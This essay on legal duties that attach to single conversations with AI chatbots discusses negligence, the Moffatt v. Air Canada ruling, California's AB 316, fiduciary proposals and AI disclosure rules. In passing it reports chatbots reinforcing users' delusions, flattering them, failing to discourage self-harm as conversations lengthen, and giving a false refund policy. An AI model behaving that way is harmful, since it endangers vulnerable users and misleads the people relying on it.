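# Legal duties in individual conversations between people and AI systems

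## What it means for a duty to attach to one conversation

A conversation-level duty is a legal obligation that a company must meet, and can breach, in a single conversation between a user and its AI chatbot. For example, the company may have to tell the user that the replies come from a machine, ask the user's age, refer a user in distress to a crisis line, or keep a record of the exchange. A system-level duty concerns how the company designs, tests or runs the service as a whole, such as a duty to assess the chatbot's risks or submit it to an audit. Legislators have mostly regulated chatbots as products, through system-level duties.

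One statute can contain both duties that attach to a single conversation and duties that don't. Colorado's House Bill 26-1263, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers public chatbots. Whiteford's *AI Regulation is Moving from Models to Moments* (2026), a law firm's note, lists among the bill's provisions disclosures that the user is dealing with AI, age estimation, and protocols for messages about self-harm. An inspector can read a protocol without opening any transcripts, whereas a disclosure is either made or not made to a particular user.

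### Who owes the duty, and what measures it

The common phrase "a chatbot's duties" conflates the question of who owes the duty with the question of what unit a regulator or court uses to measure compliance. That unit might be the product, the user or the conversation.

An AI system is not a legal person. It cannot own money, answer a lawsuit or pay a fine, so a duty that applies in a conversation still falls on a company, or on a professional who uses the system at work. The company is usually either the developer, which trains the underlying AI model, or the operator, which makes a chatbot available to users. One company may be both. Technical definitions do not determine which of them has the duty. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) points out that the OECD, an intergovernmental body, deliberately left liability out of its definition of an AI system,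 which shaped the EU's AI Act. The paper also describes a Chinese case in which a court convicted the makers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them and not the underlying model, because components of the app had elicited the obscene replies.

Compliance with a conversation-level duty is judged separately in each conversation, but the duty can fall on different parties. For comparison, a bank must hold enough capital, and a regulator checks this against the whole balance sheet. The bank must also tell each borrower what a loan costs, and a borrower who never received the figures has a complaint however well the bank treated everyone else.

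For chatbots the gap between these two measures is wide. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found severe potential for distorting the user's picture of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. An auditor could reasonably call that a low rate. But one in 1,000 would still be 1,500 conversations in that sample alone, and under a conversation-level duty each of them would need its own answer. (The researchers measured the potential for harm, which is not the same as harm.)

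Some AI law uses a unit even larger than the product. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that rules based on computing power, such as the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations during training, regulate the trained model. Ansari asks which controls would be available if the law instead regulated each inference call, meaning one run of the model to produce an output. The smaller unit makes it harder to say who owes the duty, because the company that trained the model is often not the one that serves the replies.

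### What a conversation is made of

Sun and colleagues define a model as its architecture and its parameters, the numbers set by training. The system is the model plus everything around it, including the interface for text input and output. The model can stay the same from one user to the next while nearly everything else varies.

In a single exchange, the user typically sends a message, and the operator's software places it at the end of a longer text. That text begins with system instructions that the operator wrote and the user usually cannot see, followed by the earlier messages of the conversation. The software may also add stored memory (facts kept from previous conversations) and documents it has just looked up. The model computes a reply from this text piece by piece, usually with some randomness in the choice of words. Separate programs called filters may block the user's message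 before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user.

Several parties shape a single reply. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, from businesses that build on its models, and from users. The inputs to a reply also last for different lengths of time. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) separates material that persists until someone revises it, such as a maintained library of clinical guidelines, from text assembled for one request, which disappears with the session. Either can alter replies without changing the model, and the paper recommends that companies document recurring updates to the persistent material.

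A test of a model on its own is weak evidence about a product built on it. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) compared four models as advisers, with content filtering set to its minimum to observe the models and not the products around them. The paper warns that commercial assistants built on those models may behave differently.

### Why the same product can comply once and then fail

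One reason is that chatbots can behave worse as a conversation gets longer. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, selected 589 stretches of conversation, and had a range of models answer the user's messages in them, with another model grading the answers. When 350 more of the earlier messages were included, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In a separate analysis that controlled for what the chatbot had already said, 100 extra messages raised delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points and reduced how often models discouraged harm by about the same amount, but had no clear effect on flattery or on active help with harm. The direction of these effects is more reliable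 than the exact figures, because the sample was small and the grading method matched human judgement only 77.9% of the time.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. The company said a chatbot might correctly give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes the passage. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced changes meant to help ChatGPT detect risk that emerges over time.

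The user's circumstances are another reason a duty attaches to one conversation, since they can make the same reply unsafe. "What should I take for a headache?" is a clear question, but an answer that is good for most people may be dangerous for somebody who is pregnant, has liver disease or takes blood thinners. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing facts matter by giving five models 1,034 synthetic patient cases with about half of the symptoms removed. The models put the exact diagnosis first in 0.6% to 11.0% of cases when they answered directly or after rewording the question, and in 57.7% to 71.1% when a separate program first asked follow-up questions and passed on the answers.

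Those numbers somewhat overstate the benefit of follow-up questions. A simulated patient answered from the full record, which real patients cannot do, and the models already named the right broad category of illness at least about three-quarters of the time without asking anything. The test also had a weakness, since always guessing viral sinusitis would have scored 29%. Still, asking questions helped a great deal, while rewording achieved almost nothing. Even an improved model would need the user to supply facts that only the user knows.

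### Message, session, relationship or user

A drafter has at least four units to choose from when defining "conversation." Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a few very long ones account for much of the total.

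A single message is the smallest unit a duty can attach to, and the easiest to check. It suits a duty with a clear trigger, meaning the fact that brings the duty into force. In the same study, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of those cases. But a duty applied mechanically to every message would make a chatbot repeat the same hotline number in each reply of a long and painful exchange.

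The session runs from the opening of a chat to its end, and is what most people mean by a conversation. It suits a duty to disclose at the start, but the operator's design decides where a session ends. A statute that leaves the word undefined would put a user who keeps one chat open for weeks under different rules from a user who starts a new one every morning.

The continuing relationship includes all the sessions between one user and one service. Stored memory can connect the sessions, and so can the user. One person in the chat logs got a ritual text from the chatbot, meant to preserve its "personality", and pasted it into conversation after conversation. A regulator who looked at each session separately would not see that they were connected.

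Finally, a duty should attach to the user when it depends on a fact about the person, such as being a child, that may matter across several accounts or services. A company can apply such a duty only if it knows who the person is, which reduces that person's privacy. Privacy already limits what researchers can see. Sharma and colleagues could study only single transcripts for this reason, although they argue that the problem they studied compounds when it is repeated.

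A statute can use one unit to trigger a duty and another to judge compliance. For example, a single message might trigger the duty, and the company's response might then be judged over the rest of the session, so that the AI system would not have to keep repeating a hotline number.

### Regulating models, uses, conduct or interactions

Lawmakers choose what to target as well as the unit a duty attaches to. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a May 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes three targets. Model-level regulation puts the most capable models under formal oversight. Use-level regulation sets rules for each anticipated use, such as in classrooms, police departments and insurance, and the post places the European Union in this category. Conduct-level regulation is neutral about technology, so the same fraud law applies whether or not the fraudster used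 a chatbot, and legislators amend existing law only where it falls short.

The post favours conduct-level rules and argues against use-level rules with the example of the AI Act, which bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Anyone can point a phone at a face and ask ChatGPT what the person is feeling, so a general-purpose product may become unlawful when somebody carries it into a school, even though a teacher may lawfully read the same face unaided. The policy analyst Sam Hammond, whom the post criticises, had argued that rules based on use often reach further than rules aimed at a technology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed and added that checking everyone's use tends towards universal surveillance, whereas a laboratory can comply with a technology rule on its own. This is a serious objection to conversation-level duties, because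 a person or software has to examine conversations to learn whether the company met them.

Interaction-level regulation focuses on the contact between a system and a person. Whiteford's legal unit is the "moment" when a system deals with someone or influences a decision. One model might summarise internal meetings, rank job applicants, answer questions about healthcare and produce advertising, and different rules could apply to each use. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose regulating the screens and controls through which people use AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. They identify six design patterns that regulators could use, drawn from 22 existing systems. One possible rule would require that users can edit an agent's memory. This rule concerns interaction, but it is still a system-level duty because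 an inspector can check the feature once for all users. It would become a conversation-level duty only if the company were legally responsible for what one user saw on one occasion.

### Harm that builds up

The argument for regulating interactions depends on where harm comes from. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that testing a general-purpose model in isolation cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, because these depend on how people use the model and what others build around it. The paper's example is a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause critical harm.

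The best evidence for this argument comes from research on psychological harm. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The script followed an isolated, sleepless user from mild odd experiences into psychotic thinking. Four models engaged naively with the user's ideas throughout. Over the month, they responded to the decline by explaining less and comforting more, but never treated it as a possible illness. Another model, GPT-5.1 Instant, settled on a clinical view by day 21 but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. A grader who saw only one day's reply might have found little wrong with it.

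Each model went through the fixed script only once, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so the results don't show how today's products rank. But the pattern matches clinicians' descriptions. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), most cases of psychosis associated with chatbots begin with harmless everyday use and worsen gradually, though nobody has established that the chatbots cause the illness. User ratings are also a poor way to detect such problems. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions.

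None of this by itself establishes a need for conversation-level duties. If short tests miss harm that develops slowly, a legislator can require longer tests, and *DelusionEval* shows that researchers can build them. Harm that accumulates over a month may also go undetected under a duty that applies to one session at a time. The headache question gives a stronger reason for conversation-level duties, because no test, however long, can include the particular facts of a future user's situation.

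### An example: stopping a medicine

Suppose a user writes that a new medicine is making them dizzy and asks whether it is safe to stop. *Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) uses almost the same question in a set of safety tests, and counts any instruction to start or stop a treatment, correct or not, as risk-bearing language.

A system-level duty would require the operator to test the service on many such questions, including in long conversations, before release and after each major update. The operator would have to set a limit on how often the chatbot may tell people to stop a medicine without good grounds, and fix the service if the chatbot exceeds it. An inspector could verify all this from the company's files.

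A conversation-level duty would begin when this user asks. It might require the service to find out which medicine it is and what other conditions the user has, not to tell the user to stop until it has the answers, and to direct the user to the prescriber or a pharmacist. Software could check some of these steps automatically, but whether the reply counts as medical advice is a separate legal question. If the chatbot simply answers "yes, you can stop", the operator has breached the duty, however well the system performed in tests. The system-level duty is breached separately if the operator never ran a test, even when this user's reply was faultless.

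Whether an operator has breached its duty can depend on whether the statute measures compliance by the session or by the relationship. For example, a user might ask about a medicine today after saying in a session three weeks ago that it is a blood thinner, a fact the service stored. If the statute measures by the session, the operator complies by having the chatbot ask again. If it measures by the relationship, a reply that ignores the stored fact may be a breach, even though nothing in today's transcript looks wrong.

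## Choosing who owes the duty

In the example of the dizzy patient, the operator had to make sure that the chatbot asked about the medicine before answering. A legislator could instead place a duty on the developer, on a doctor or pharmacist who uses the chatbot at work, or on the user. A duty protects people only if its holder can carry it out, so the choice should depend largely on what each party can see and change during the conversation.

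### What each party can see and change

The developer does most of its work before the conversation starts. It can train the model to ask about other medicines, and test whether it does. The advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2023) points out that developers know more than operators about a system's testing and training data, and may not pass that knowledge on. It argues that developers should bear more of the liability in such cases. Once a conversation begins, what the developer can do depends on how it supplies the model. If the operator sends every message to the developer's servers, the developer could in principle block a reply, though it may know little about the operator's product or its users. If the operator has downloaded the model and runs it on its own machines, the developer cannot see or change the conversation. A developer can therefore owe a duty to test the model and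 tell operators the results, but it is badly placed to disclose information to each user.

The operator writes the system instructions, designs the screen, decides what the service remembers and usually stores the transcript. It can therefore perform nearly every duty a statute might attach to a conversation, including showing a disclosure, having the chatbot ask a question, giving a crisis line and keeping a record. But an operator usually can't retrain a model it licenses from someone else. If the model ignores an instruction to ask about other medicines, the operator can add a filter, change supplier or withdraw the feature.

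A professional can examine the patient, read the medical file and check the chatbot's answer before anyone acts on it. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group whose earlier legal statements English courts have often cited, published a statement on liability for AI harms. Whittaker, a member of the statement's expert group, writes in a summary, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, that a professional may be negligent for using an unsuitable model, failing to check its output, or not using AI where a competent colleague would have. An NHS trust owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate, so it cannot escape liability by blaming the developer of a faulty tool.

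Tech Policy Press' *AI companies should be liable for the illegal conduct of AI chatbots* proposes assigning liability according to whether a licensed professional provides the service. Professionals would answer for any errors in their service, whether or not they used AI. If a user went directly to a chatbot, with no professional involved, for something that only a licensed person may provide, the company behind the chatbot would be responsible.

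The user knows things that nobody else in the conversation knows, and can reject the advice. But Lange (2026) observes in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that users cannot inspect the training data or the company's monitoring, so they cannot check whose interests the system serves. Legislators have little reason to impose a duty on the people a statute is meant to protect. Courts can still consider the user's conduct, for example by reducing damages when a claimant was careless. Smakman (2025) warns in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* that this may penalise people for trusting a product designed to win their trust.

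Several parties often share control of an AI system. Lange argues that duties should follow control, so that each party answers for the part it controls, such as the training objectives or the monitoring. This is sensible for system-level duties, but for a duty in a single conversation it encourages each company to blame the other, and the user may not know that the developer exists. A statute can avoid this by assigning the duty to the operator. New York's bill S7263 does this and excludes companies that only license the technology to the operator.

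### Negligence for a false statement

If no statute specifies who owes a duty, older law applies. A contract between the user and the company will often settle who bears a loss. Without one, a user who loses money because of a chatbot's false statement would usually have to sue for negligence.

English law contains no general duty to avoid careless statements that cost other people money. The main exception comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, a 1963 decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. The advertising agency Hedley Byrne wanted to know whether a client could pay its debts. The client's bank, Heller, gave a favourable reference, but the client collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000. The judges held that a person who assumes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to someone who reasonably relies on it, even if, as here, the two have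 no contract. The agency still lost its case, because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility".

A claim about a chatbot has to go through the same steps, after a first step of deciding whose statement it was. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* explains that someone must have made the statement, or had it made on their behalf, and that no English authority establishes that an AI tool can make a statement on a company's behalf. The final version of the taskforce's statement suggests that a company may be responsible if it holds the chatbot out as communicating for it. A business that puts a chatbot on its own website probably does so. Someone who merely passes on text as the output of an AI, without knowing whether it is true, probably does not, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

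The claimant must then show an assumption of responsibility, which courts judge objectively. On the taskforce's draft view, a developer will generally need to know that people are likely to act on the information for a known purpose. It need not know the particular user. Knowing of a group, such as a website's visitors, is enough. The developer of a specialised legal or medical product is therefore much easier to sue than the developer of a general-purpose model. The final statement suggests that updating an application after release could support a finding that its developer assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* lists this among the conclusions that may surprise readers.

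A company's marketing and disclaimers can also affect its liability. Jasper Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, argues that a company that sells an "intelligent assistant" may be held to the standard of a human secretary for the assistant's advice. Heller escaped liability through a disclaimer, but Wong doubts that a general disclaimer should always be enough, because it would be odd for one to remove all responsibility from a human who gave detailed legal or medical advice for a fee. He also argues that a company should not be liable for medical advice merely because its chatbot produced it, since users can manipulate chatbots into producing almost anything. He expects courts to ask what purpose the company's statements about the product served.

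Reliance must be reasonable. HSF Kramer lists relevant facts, including how the company presented the tool, whether it was for consumers or professionals, and what people generally expect of language models. The user's prompts may also be evidence of how well the user understood the tool.

To prove breach, the claimant must show carelessness. Under the taskforce's final statement, the carelessness must lie in the decisions that allowed the false output, such as those about design, testing and deployment, and not in the output itself. On that approach, a lawsuit about one conversation depends on evidence about the whole system, and a user who received a false answer from a carefully tested service could lose. The claimant must also prove a loss that would not have happened without the carelessness.

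In *Care for Chatbots* (2025), Wills says that one difficulty with statements produced by a language model is deciding who controls the system, and so who is making the statement. Wills would give more weight to who understands how the system works than to whose hardware it runs on. This could favour suing the developer rather than an operator that knows only what the product does.

Another difficulty is that a chatbot can advise a user about that user's own blood thinner while no human at the company knows the user exists. Heller, by contrast, knew that somebody wanted a reference for a particular client. Courts have assumed that a person who responds to somebody else's situation must know something about it. Wills proposes redefining knowledge so that a company can owe a duty to such a user.

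The hardest problem is how breach relates to causation. Suppose an operator uses an untested model to answer medical questions. The model happens to give an answer that a careful doctor could also have given, but following it harms the patient. A court could find that the operator breached its duty but that the breach did not cause the injury, or that there was no breach. Wills points out that this choice affects whether using a language model can itself be a breach. A statute that requires a specific act in the conversation, such as asking about other medicines, avoids part of this problem because failing to do the act is the breach.

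### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept these requests after travel.

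Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

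Moffatt had to prove five elements of negligent misrepresentation:

- **Duty of care:** Rivers found one in the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer.
- **Untrue or misleading statement:** The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own policy.
- **Negligence:** The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.
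- **Reasonable reliance:** Moffatt had no reason to know that the linked page was more reliable than the chatbot.
- **Loss:** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

The tribunal calculated that the two flights should have cost $979.48 and awarded the difference, $650.88. With interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. (The two ticket prices add up to ten dollars more than the total that the tribunal used, so the damages were slightly too low.)

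The decision carries little weight as precedent. The tribunal handles small claims informally and may accept evidence that a court would exclude. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on documents. Air Canada relied on terms in its contract with passengers without producing them, and gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. A better-prepared company might have done better on both points. As Wong notes, Rivers found a duty of care without citing authority for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to an email list on private law, Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

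The outcome is easier to defend than the reasoning. In the same email discussion, the barrister Matthew Hoyle pointed out that Air Canada should lose even if the chatbot were a separate person, because putting it on the website to answer customers gave it apparent authority, as it would a human agent in a live chat. The finding of negligence is weaker because Rivers heard no evidence about how anyone had tested the chatbot, and seems to have inferred carelessness largely from the contradiction between its reply and the linked page. That is close to judging the single conversation, whereas the UK taskforce would look at the decisions behind it.

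### The defence that the AI acted on its own

A California statute bars a version of Air Canada's argument. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analysed an earlier version of the bill, found no case in which such a defence had succeeded and described the bill as preventive. It cited *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt, quoting a BBC report that attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, although it was the tribunal's paraphrase. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that judges might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text addresses this by expressly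 allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

AB 316 therefore removes a defense but does not create a duty or specify who owes one. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. A hospital and the developer of its chatbot could both be defendants, and each could present evidence that the other was more at fault.

The difficult cases will be those in which a company admits that its system caused the harm but argues that nobody could have foreseen it. For a system with unpredictable outputs, this can come close to the argument the statute forbids. The UK taskforce reached a similar position without legislation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes its conclusion that developers or operators would very probably be liable for harm from autonomous acts, unless acts "of the kind in question" were unforeseeable.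 Under that test, if dangerous medical answers in general were foreseeable, a company could not excuse one by showing that it had never seen those exact words.

### Fiduciary duties

Negligence requires care, but it does not require a company to put the user's interests first. Fiduciary law does. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has power over another person's important interests and has undertaken to act for that person. Several scholars want to extend this standard to companies that offer chatbots. Lange argues that a company gives such an undertaking through design, by building a system that appears attentive to the user and encourages reliance over weeks or months. On this view companion chatbots clearly qualify, and a general-purpose assistant can too if someone uses it for months and entrusts it with personal information. Lange derives four duties:

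- **Loyalty:** The company must not let its interest in keeping users engaged shape the system at their expense.
- **Care:** It must use informed judgement, which includes looking for harms that build up too slowly for users to notice.
- **Good faith:** It must change the system only for purposes consistent with the relationship in which users have invested.
- **Candour:** It must tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, at the start and whenever something important changes, such as the model or its memory.

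A fiduciary can breach these duties without causing harm. For example, a trustee who puts trust money into a business in which she has a personal stake breaches her duty even when the investment pays off for the trust.

The main objection is that a company with millions of users, and shareholders who expect a profit, cannot be loyal to each user. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised it in 2019 against an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as "information fiduciaries". If a company earns more when people spend longer on its service, its managers face a conflict between users and shareholders in nearly every design decision. Users' interests can also conflict with one another, a problem that Lange leaves for later work. Khan and Pozen also worried that the duty would be hard to enforce at scale and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger regulation.

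Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, replies that law firms and medical practices could raise the same objections about cost and difficulty, yet they serve many clients under such duties. The company could still seek engagement, as long as it put users' interests first. Company directors must also obey many laws that reduce profits, and a statutory duty to users would be another. Lange replies by limiting the duties to extended relationships and applying the usual rules for conflicts of interest. A company must eliminate a conflict if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise it, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who design the chatbot's behaviour. If neither is possible, it must stop the activity.

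These replies deal with shareholders better than with the technology. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but Lange concedes that a chatbot company may optimise the system itself for engagement, and that current methods struggle to separate that aim from the advice. Loyalty is also very hard to judge from one conversation. A flattering reply might come from a commercial decision or from training on ratings by people who liked flattery, and the transcript will not show which. Lange therefore proposes system-level remedies, such as independent reviews and audit trails.

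A duty of candour is easier to apply to individual conversations. In one of Erickson's examples, a user asks about small-business loans on a platform that has taken money from payday lenders. The chatbot would have to disclose that funding, and anyone reading the transcript could see whether it did.

### An open-ended duty of care

Other proposals keep the duty of care but broaden it. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, compared Australia's online safety code, the companion chatbot laws of New York and California, and OpenAI's own policies. They found that these regimes concentrate on particular harms, narrow ideas of who is vulnerable, or closely specified procedures. They argue that none adequately addresses the power a company gains by controlling a relationship that matters to the user. As a first step, they propose a general, open-ended duty of care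 on companion chatbot providers.

*Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* (Lagodinsky and Vogelezang, 2026) makes a similar proposal for the European Union, where the Commission has withdrawn a planned directive on AI liability. Lagodinsky is a member of the European Parliament and Vogelezang is his adviser. They want providers to anticipate, prevent and answer for foreseeable harms, with obligations that vary with the user's vulnerability. Their plan would also define "shared liability" to account for the victim's part in the harm without excusing the company.

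An open-ended duty can cover harms that no legislator thought to list, which is useful when products change every few months. But it leaves both companies and users uncertain. A company may learn what the duty required only when a court rules against it. For users, Smakman reports that the UK standard of care for AI assistants is already so poorly defined that a developer might not breach it by failing to prevent false legal information. Users are also unlikely to learn through their data rights how an assistant operated in their own case, and a broader duty would not by itself give them that evidence.

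The breadth of the duty affects who should owe it. A general duty of care suits whichever company controls the design, because a court can examine the choices that company made over months of development. An operator that must act during a conversation needs a more specific instruction, such as asking which medicine the user is taking before answering.

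## Consumer protection during the conversation: disclosure, reminders and access to a person

Consumer law has for decades required businesses to tell customers specific things during a conversation. In the United States, telemarketers must state certain facts when they call a household, and a salesperson who makes a sale in someone's home must explain that the buyer can cancel it. Several chatbot laws passed in 2025 and 2026 take the same approach. Most require a notice that the chatbot is not human, but the duty may begin when a reasonable person would be misled, when the conversation starts, after some hours have passed, or when a customer asks for a person, depending on the law.

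### Telephone and doorstep sales

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, has regulated telephone sales since 1995. Its *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024) requires a telemarketer who calls a consumer to disclose who the seller is, that the call is meant to sell something, and what the goods or services are. If the call promotes a prize, the telemarketer must also say that nobody has to buy anything to win. The telemarketer must disclose all this "promptly", which means before any sales pitch, according to the FTC's business guide *Who Must Comply with the Amended TSR?* The guide also says that the telemarketer must speak at an understandable pace, in the same tone and volume as the sales offer, and may not describe a sales call as a "courtesy call".

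Sellers must keep records of their calls for five years. For each call they generally log who called whom, for which seller, about what product, when, for how long (to the second) and with which script. The FTC decided it needed these records to check compliance and find customers who may have been injured. A missing record is itself a violation, unless the seller has sound procedures and corrects an inadvertent gap within 30 days of discovering it. A stored chatbot transcript would be better evidence of what the customer was told, because the log and script show only what the telemarketer was supposed to say.

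The rule treats abandoned calls more leniently. A telemarketer abandons a call if someone answers and no sales representative comes on the line within two seconds. The seller isn't liable if it uses equipment that keeps abandoned calls to no more than 3% of answered calls in each 30-day period, lets the phone ring long enough, plays a recorded message identifying the seller, and keeps records. The rule therefore sets an acceptable rate for abandoned calls, which is a system-level measure, but none for leaving out the oral disclosures.

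The rule mostly exempts calls that consumers make on their own initiative, which fits chatbots poorly because users start most conversations with them. But the exemption ends if the seller uses the call to sell something else. In the FTC's example, a consumer phones a department store to ask the price of a microwave oven, and the rule applies only once the seller also tries to sell a refrigerator. The rule treats that offer as a separate transaction and requires the seller to make any disclosures that the consumer has not yet heard. It covers only telephone sales, but a legislator could apply the same idea to an airline's chatbot that answers a question about baggage and then offers travel insurance.

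Cooling-off rights protect the buyer after the conversation. Under the FTC's Cooling-Off Rule, which covers many sales made at a buyer's home, the buyer can cancel until midnight on the third business day after the sale. At the time of the sale, the seller must explain this right and provide a cancellation form. European Union law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made on the doorstep or at a distance. The buyer can cancel regardless of what the salesperson said, so nobody has to reconstruct the sales pitch. Cancellation works well for purchases, where each side can return what it received, but it would not help a patient who stopped taking a medicine because a chatbot said it was safe.

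These rules are easy to apply because a sale has a clear start, the required wording hardly varies, and an inspector can check it against a short list. A chatbot conversation may have no clear boundaries and can move from recipes to loans, so it matters much more which event triggers the duty.

### When a reasonable person would be misled

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which give humanlike responses and can sustain a relationship with a user. If a reasonable person interacting with the chatbot would be misled into believing that it was human, the operator must give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that it is not. The statute does not specify when the operator must give this notice. Oregon's SB 1546, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses nearly the same test.

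This trigger spares users a notice they don't need, but it makes it hard to tell when the duty begins. Suppose an app has "AI" in its name and offers a character called Dr Emma, who complains of a long day at the clinic. The operator could argue that the app's name prevents any confusion. A user could point to the transcript, where Dr Emma claims to have patients. A court might decide differently for two users of the same app, depending on what the character told each of them.

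An operator can't go through that argument for each user during a chat. The cautious choice is to show everyone the notice at the start, so the condition matters mainly to operators that decide not to show it and must later defend that decision.

SB 243 also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This is a system-level duty, because one warning on the app or website serves every user. Washington's HB 2225 requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks. A single false answer would not necessarily breach that duty, because the operator may have taken reasonable measures that failed.

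### At the first interaction

By default, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed they are dealing with an AI system. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A chatbot's operator will often be its provider, but a business that only uses another company's branded chatbot does not normally become its provider.

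The duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments to the AI Act adopted in 2026 did not postpone it, though they gave some existing systems until 2 December to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

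A provider need not give notice if it would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are interacting with an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider relying on this exception has to assess and demonstrate that it applies. California's test is similar, but a Californian who sues under SB 243 would normally have to prove that a reasonable person would have been misled.

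Under the non-binding guidelines, a sentence in the terms and conditions is not sufficient notice by itself. Neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant", or stating that a system "uses LLMs" without explaining what this means for the user. An AI agent that deals with other people should also disclose whom it is acting for, much as a telemarketer must name the seller.

The Commission tries to avoid "banner blindness", where people ignore a notice they see too often. It expects one prominent notice before a person's first interaction to be enough in most cases. Reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, which include AI companions, conversations with children or people in distress, and advice on health, money or law. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks or seems confused about it.

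The guidelines are less clear about returning users. Under one passage, a single notice to a particular person is usually enough, so someone who uses a chatbot every evening would be notified only once. Another passage calls for notice at least once at the start of an interactive session, which would mean notifying the same person every evening. A permanent label beside the text box, which the guidelines suggest combining with an initial notice, would largely avoid the problem.

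Article 50(1) is formally a system-level duty because it concerns how the provider designs the system. But its purpose is to inform each individual, and the Commission expects providers to keep users "effectively and consistently informed" while the system is in use. The guidelines do not settle whether a sound design is enough if a software fault hides the notice from a few hundred users, so a regulator would have to decide.

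### After a fixed time

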